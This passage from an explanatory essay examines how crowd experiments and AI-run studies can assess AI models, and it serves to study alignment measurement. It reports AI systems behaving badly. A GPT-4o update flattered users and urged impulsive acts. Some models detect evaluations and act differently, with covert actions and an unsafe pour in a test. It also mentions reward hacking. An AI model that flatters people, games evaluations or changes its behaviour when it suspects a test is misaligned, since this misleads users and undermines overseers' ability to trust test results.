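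This is good evidence that such software can expose gaps in a study's description, but it doesn't show that any finding holds up, because all the runs used simulated participants. Liu and colleagues state that these can't replace human evidence for claims about people, and the poor results in HumanStudy-Bench support this. In principle, other researchers could connect the same commands to a web page for real participants. A program that presents the right questions in the right order would make it easier to set up the repeat study, but researchers would still have to recruit and pay people. The software also works only for text-based studies.

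Keeping complete records can conflict with participants' privacy. People may mention their health, employer or family in a conversation even if the researchers ask them not to. Deliberate Lab deletes experiment data from its public version after six months. This limits the damage from a leak, but no one can check the data later unless the researchers saved a copy. Researchers can ask participants before the study for consent to share transcripts, remove identifying details, and give other researchers controlled access to text that is too sensitive to publish. The model's instructions and settings usually contain no personal information, so privacy is rarely a reason to withhold them.

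### Studies run by AI agents

AI agents can now do much of the work of running a study, which could make repeats cheaper. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that produced three psychology papers about visual memory, mental rotation and the vividness of mental images. Its agents proposed hypotheses, wrote preregistrations, prepared the recruitment on Prolific, analysed the data and wrote the papers. People supplied the ready-made tasks and launched the study. Several of the researchers work for Explore Science, the company that owns the system and funded the project.

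The study recruited 288 people, 277 of whom provided usable data. All three papers used this dataset, although the system had calculated that the third paper needed 566 people. If that plan aimed for the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, 277 people would give only about a 50% chance. The evidence for the third paper's conclusion that the relationships it tested were negligible is therefore weaker than planned.

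Human experts found the papers clearly written and many of the statistical methods appropriate, but they also found errors. One paper did not discuss a significant relationship visible in its own table. Another treated two perfectly correlated measures as independent. The third reported a preregistered threshold of 70% in one place and an applied threshold of 65% in another. Preregistration is useful only if someone compares the plan with the final paper, whether a person or an AI agent wrote the paper.

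Wehr and colleagues also had the system repeat the third study five times from the design stage onwards. The analyses differed considerably, but all five runs reached the same broad conclusions. This suggests that the conclusions didn't depend on a particular choice of analysis. Every run used the same participants' data, however, so the repeats don't show whether the conclusions would hold for other people.

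In *AUTO-PSYCH*, Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) had agents collect new data. Participants saw two sequences of coin flips and chose the one that looked more random. The agents selected the sequences, built the web experiment and recruited people through Prolific, then used the answers to revise their theories and design the next round. The researchers ran this process three times from the same starting point, and each run had three rounds of 40 people. Collecting the data for each round took 25 to 48 minutes.

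Each of the three independent series ended with a theory that fitted the data better than the four starting theories from the literature, although in one series the improvement was slight. The new theories made similar predictions but explained them differently, so the predictions were more reproducible than the explanation. In two series, the winning theory assumed that people compare a sequence with a mental picture of randomness. In the third, it assumed that people judge whether a fair coin or a more regular process produced the sequence. If Prystawski and colleagues had run only one series, they might have presented its explanation as the answer.

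Automation can also multiply weak studies. Wehr and colleagues' system cost an average of about $114 per paper, compared with about $4,500 for the participants. Once the data exist, another paper is therefore cheap. If an agent tests 20 independent hypotheses that are all false, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, the chance of at least one significant result is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Twenty such papers would cost about $2,280, half as much as the participants. Anyone who published only the ones with significant results could put many false findings into journals. Wehr and colleagues themselves warn of automated searches for significant results, and both teams worry that the number of papers could overwhelm peer reviewers.

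An AI-run study is also hard to repeat in full. Wehr and colleagues published their data and analysis code, but the workflow that produced them is proprietary. Prystawski and colleagues published their code, but their agents depend on a preview version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. If Google retires that version, other researchers will have to use a different model to design the experiments, even if they can recruit similar participants.

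Automation is most likely to help when agents follow a plan that someone else has already published, use new participants and prompts, and report the outcome whatever it is. This would save researchers much of the work of rebuilding an experiment, but they would still have to pay participants. Repeating an experiment like Wehr and colleagues' with 288 new people would cost about $4,500, roughly 40 times as much as producing another paper from the old data.

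## What can crowd experiments say about alignment?

A study can give the same result every time and still measure the wrong thing. This is a particular risk with alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers or users intend, including when nobody is checking. Crowd participants can report whether they like a model's answers, but alignment also depends on whether the answers are true or harmful, and on what the model does in situations no participant sees.

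Researchers might use a crowd experiment to support any of three claims about a model, and each claim needs more evidence than the one above it:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Why the claim above isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| People approve of the model's behaviour | Ratings or choices from the relevant people | – |
| The model behaved well in the situations tested | A check of its answers against facts or rules fixed beforehand | People can approve of false or harmful answers |
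| The model will behave well elsewhere | Tests in varied situations, and predictions that hold outside the study | The model may behave differently in a test, or the test may leave out the situations that matter |

### The update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it three days later because it made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

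The update had passed OpenAI's review. Its automated test results generally looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. These users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive reactions. None of the pre-release tests specifically tracked sycophancy.

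The A/B test may have measured approval accurately, but it was a mistake to treat approval as evidence of good behaviour. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs ratings to the signals it trained the model on, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. If a company trains a model to earn good ratings, higher ratings can't show whether the model has become more helpful or only better at pleasing people. OpenAI changed several things at once, so the case doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

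A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose users are wrong about 30% of the things they ask about. They approve of 90% of answers that rightly agree with them, 80% of answers that wrongly agree and 60% of answers that rightly disagree. A model that always tells the truth gets an approval rate of

0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 60% = 81%

and a model that always agrees gets

0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 80% = 87%

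Training on these ratings would favour the model that always agrees with users, although it is wrong 30% of the time. Training on human approval can therefore raise approval without raising correctness. The outcome depends on how well users notice errors. If they approved of only 50% of the answers that wrongly agreed with them, the agreeable model's approval rate would be 78%, lower than the truthful model's.

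In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the case, OpenAI promised to let more users test models before release, among other measures. More testers would help if they noticed problems that the existing testers missed. If they only added more ratings of the same kind, OpenAI would measure the 87% and the 81% more precisely but still pick the wrong model.

### How much agreement do people want?

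Whether people prefer sycophantic answers depends on what researchers compare them with. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two, participants imagined being someone whom readers of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that affirmed or criticised that person's actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Participants rated the affirming answers 9% to 15% higher in quality.

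Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, one was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, and two were instructed to be sycophantic, one mildly and one strongly. They first tested each version without participants by repeatedly pushing it towards a wrong answer. They then recruited 200 people through Prolific to each discuss three policy questions with one of the versions. One question was whether a four-day working week should become standard.

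| Version | Correct answers under pressure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% |

Participants gave the accuracy-first version an average of 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the version without instructions. They also found it less respectful and less trustworthy. But neither sycophantic version got significantly better ratings than the one without instructions.

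This doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers, because the participants discussed matters of opinion and never saw the factual errors in the table. The instructions may have changed the model's warmth as well as its willingness to disagree, so people may have disliked only the way it disagreed.

Together with two other experiments, these results suggest that people like some agreement but don't want ever more of it:

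| Study | Comparison | Which got better ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Affirming or critical | Affirming |
| Naveed and Fain | Ordinary or accuracy-first | Ordinary |
| Naveed and Fain | Ordinary or explicitly sycophantic | No clear difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary or more sycophantic | Ordinary |
| *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* | Supportive or openly sycophantic | Supportive |

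In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people rated replies to personal and work conflicts. They rated neutral or supportive replies higher in quality than critical ones, but their ratings fell once the replies became openly sycophantic.

Ordinary chatbots may already be close to the level of agreement people prefer. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the standard opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models and found that the average model was about as sycophantic as their ordinary chatbot, with no clear trend over time. If chatbots are already near the preferred level, users' ratings may discourage blatant flattery but would do little to correct the milder kind, which is harder to notice.

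### What agreement does to people's judgement

In Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, people who talked to the affirming chatbot felt more in the right than those who talked to the critical one, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The researchers then analysed messages that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. After a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after an affirming one. This analysis was exploratory, but it measured behaviour rather than self-ratings.

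The live experiment can't establish that the affirming chatbot made people's judgement worse, because nobody knew who was at fault in the participants' real conflicts, and some may have been right to refuse an apology. The evidence of harm is stronger in the experiments with imagined conflicts, where independent readers had already judged the person to be in the wrong, though those readers shared the norms of one online forum. The affirming chatbot also wasn't compared with a neutral one, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues explain that they didn't include a neutral chatbot because participants often took supposedly neutral replies as approval.

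A task with a known answer avoids this problem. In Batista and Griffiths' number game, 11.8% of people using a chatbot instructed to praise their thinking enthusiastically found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those using the default chatbot. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that praise made things worse. People who saw random sequences found the rule much more often, which suggests that the choice of examples mattered more than the tone. Cheng and colleagues varied tone separately in one of their experiments with imagined conflicts, and a warm, human-like style had no significant effect on how right people felt. Removing flattering phrases may therefore leave the more harmful part of sycophancy in place.

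High approval can also come without practical benefit. Naveed and Fain had another 198 people write two emails and revise them with feedback from one of the four versions. The quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly between versions. But the tasks were easy and an LLM marked the emails, so the study could have missed a difference.

### When a model recognises a test

Even if experts confirm that every answer in a study was good, the model may behave differently elsewhere. One possible reason is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for this ability, explains that awareness can bias test results in either direction. A model may behave well because it recognises a test, or badly because it recognises that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

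Models can often tell tests from real use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research in which leading models sorted transcripts into these two categories far more accurately than chance. It also cites an experiment by Schoen and colleagues (2025), who edited a model's written reasoning to add or remove passages about being tested. These edits changed how often the model took covert actions, which is better evidence of causation than a correlation.

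But recognising a test doesn't always change behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models' statements that they were in a test had little effect on their behaviour. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation, so the evaluator couldn't tell whether good results would carry over to ordinary use.

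*SayDo* (2026) tests whether models act safely in chat and when they control a simulated robot. Among hazardous tasks with visible reasoning, the reasoning suggested suspicion of a test in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of episodes with continuous robot control. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it showed such suspicion and 39% of the others. If the suspicion caused the whole difference, and the model had it in half of all tests, the measured rate would be

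0.5 × 24% + 0.5 × 39% = 31.5%

while the rate in real use would be 39%. But suspicion may simply be more common in tasks with an obvious hazard, where the model would have been careful anyway. In one episode, a model's reasoning raised the possibility that the right response to a test was to refuse, then concluded that the test probably wanted it to pour a liquid. It poured.

Researchers can't rule out test awareness by searching a model's reasoning for mentions of a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats such mentions as a lower bound on awareness, because a model may recognise a test without writing about it.

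Real people write the messages in a crowd experiment, so the conversations may look more like ordinary use. Fixed topics, a limit of a few turns and instructions to play a role could still allow the model to detect that it is being tested. Researchers can check this by mixing transcripts from the study with ordinary conversations and asking the model to identify which are which. If it does no better than chance, evaluation awareness is a less likely explanation for its good behaviour.

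Rare failures are a separate problem, even for a model that never recognises a test. If a model behaves badly in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, a study with 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of finding nothing. With no failures in 1,000 independent conversations, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about

3 / 1,000 = 0.3%

ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to figures that Conlon and Schwardmann cite. If each user had one conversation a week, a rate of 0.3% would mean 2.7 million bad conversations a week. The 0.3% limit applies only to conversations like those in the study.

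### What cooperation in a game can show

In a typical economic game, a model and a stranger can each cooperate or take advantage of the other. A model that keeps cooperating does not necessarily have a stable disposition to treat people fairly, because a selfish player can behave in exactly the same way. This limits what the games can show about character, even though they seem to test it more directly than ratings do.

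Suppose two players each earn 3 points per round if both cooperate and 1 point if neither does. A player who betrays a cooperating partner earns 5 points. The partner cooperates until the first betrayal and never again afterwards. If δ is the chance that the game continues after each round, a player who always cooperates expects to earn

3 / (1 − δ)

and one who betrays the partner at once and never cooperates again expects

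5 + δ / (1 − δ)

Cooperating earns at least as many expected points as betrayal when δ, the chance of another round, is 0.5 or more. At a 90% chance, the expected totals are 30 points for cooperating and 14 for betrayal. Cooperation therefore doesn't show whether a player cares about the partner or only wants points.

A single round removes this motive but leaves others. The model loses nothing of its own when it gives up points or someone else's money, and it may have learned the expected answer in training. A stranger in a game also usually can't offer what would tempt a model in real use, such as a way to finish a difficult task by breaking a rule.

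Researchers can learn more from a game when they vary the reasons for cooperating. They can change the payoffs, hide the model's choices from the partner, describe the same game as a business deal, or make cooperation conflict with an instruction. If the model cooperates only in the familiar version, the result applies only to that version. Cooperation in every version is stronger evidence of a general tendency, but it still covers only the kinds of situation the researchers thought of.

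### Testing how well people detect errors

Crowd experiments are better suited to a related question, how well people can supervise a model. If researchers know which answers are wrong, they can measure how often participants catch the errors. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong, and people reject 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. They accept 4 wrong answers and 72 right ones, so the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

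4 / 76 ≈ 5.3%

Human review would roughly halve the error rate, at the cost of 18 good answers. A satisfaction score couldn't reveal this.

Debate is one proposal for improving this kind of supervision. Two AI models argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which answer is right. Each debater is meant to expose the other's errors, so that the judge can supervise models that know more than the judge does.

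Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested the idea in five experiments with 507 people from Prolific. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the participants began with a mistaken general belief about their topic. Each participant chose the statement that seemed true, read a debate and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. In a comparison condition, a single copy argued for one statement, which could be the false one.

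| Condition | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate with a group vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate with a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Only the gain from an ordinary debate and the two gains with voting were statistically significant. The voting results came from a new analysis of judgements from the debate and deliberation experiments, so they aren't independent evidence.

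Accuracy rose 16 points after the debate, from 41.3% (38 of 92 correct) to 57.6% (53 of 92). The gain makes debate look more effective than the final score does. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so a debate that only made people doubt their first choice and guess again would have raised accuracy to about 50%. The 95% confidence interval for the final score, about 47% to 68%, includes chance. The study is reasonable evidence that debate helps people correct mistaken beliefs, but it doesn't show that a single person becomes a reliable judge.

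Voting can help once individual judges do better than chance. If three independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right with probability

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 ≈ 65%

If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 35% of the time, because voting also amplifies shared mistakes. Group discussion after the debate didn't improve accuracy further.

Judges' confidence also helped predict their accuracy. When Carro and colleagues combined the debate and deliberation data and kept only judgements with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy was 75%. A company could accept these judgements and send the rest to experts. But only 27.6% of judgements were this confident, and a quarter of those were wrong.

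AI judges started out much more accurate when the researchers gave them no mistaken beliefs, probably because they already knew many of the answers. Debate then raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but that change wasn't statistically significant. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used claims about COVID-19, people were right 70.1% of the time with debate, and AI judges with human-like profiles were right 78.5% of the time. So an AI judge can be more accurate than a person without gaining more from the debate.

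Carro and colleagues explain that earlier debate experiments had mixed results. Debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Without that advantage, it didn't consistently beat judges who answered the question directly. All such experiments also need questions that researchers can answer themselves, while supervising a more capable model may involve questions that nobody can check. Non-experts judging specialist topics are a reasonable stand-in for people supervising such a model, but nobody knows how far the results carry over.

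### Building a better measure of alignment

Researchers need several measures of a trait such as honesty or sycophancy, because each measure can fail in a different way. Naveed and Fain's two sycophantic versions both validated users 94.3% of the time on one benchmark, but one kept the right answer under pressure five times as often as the other. Measuring only validation would have missed this difference.

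*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) compared 33 alignment tests across several models. Tests of the same trait often agreed, including two tests of sycophancy. Two tests of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task, did not. At least one of those two must be measuring something narrower than its name suggests, unless the disagreement comes from noise. Noise alone can hide a real relationship, because

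observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

where a reliability of 1 means a measure with no random error. If two measures have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7 and a true correlation of 0.8, the observed correlation will be only about 0.52.

Strong agreement can also mislead. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) scored 24 models on 37 behaviours and found that one general factor explained 60.2% of the variation. This factor had a correlation of 0.72 with the models' general capability, so it may not measure alignment alone. Some models may score well because they better understand what the test requires. A measure of alignment therefore also needs to predict good behaviour among models of similar capability.

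Raters can also share a bias. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) proposes a check that crowd experiments could borrow. Researchers instruct copies of one model to behave in known ways, for example from very critical to very flattering, and see whether the scores rank the copies correctly. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) developed a questionnaire with three samples of almost 300 Prolific participants, who rated chatbots in conversations between a chatbot and another person. The scale measures perceived sycophancy, so it may miss some sycophancy that people don't recognize. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often called sycophantic models "objective" or "fair". People may notice flattery more easily when it is aimed at someone else.

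The most demanding check is whether a score predicts what a model does outside the study. Asking the model about itself isn't enough. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' answers to a personality questionnaire with people's ratings of 2,500 of their responses to other prompts, and found that the two diverged. A crowd experiment could rank several models for honesty, publish the ranking, and then test whether it holds for new users, longer conversations and tasks where lying would help the model succeed. As with prompts, adding such situations would usually improve the measure more than adding participants.

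Ordinary use can provide the final test. OpenAI monitored early use for the first two days after the GPT-4o update, then began to reverse the update. If it had predicted before the update how often the model would endorse a harmful plan, and then checked a random sample of conversations from consenting users, it could have tested its evaluations as well as the model.
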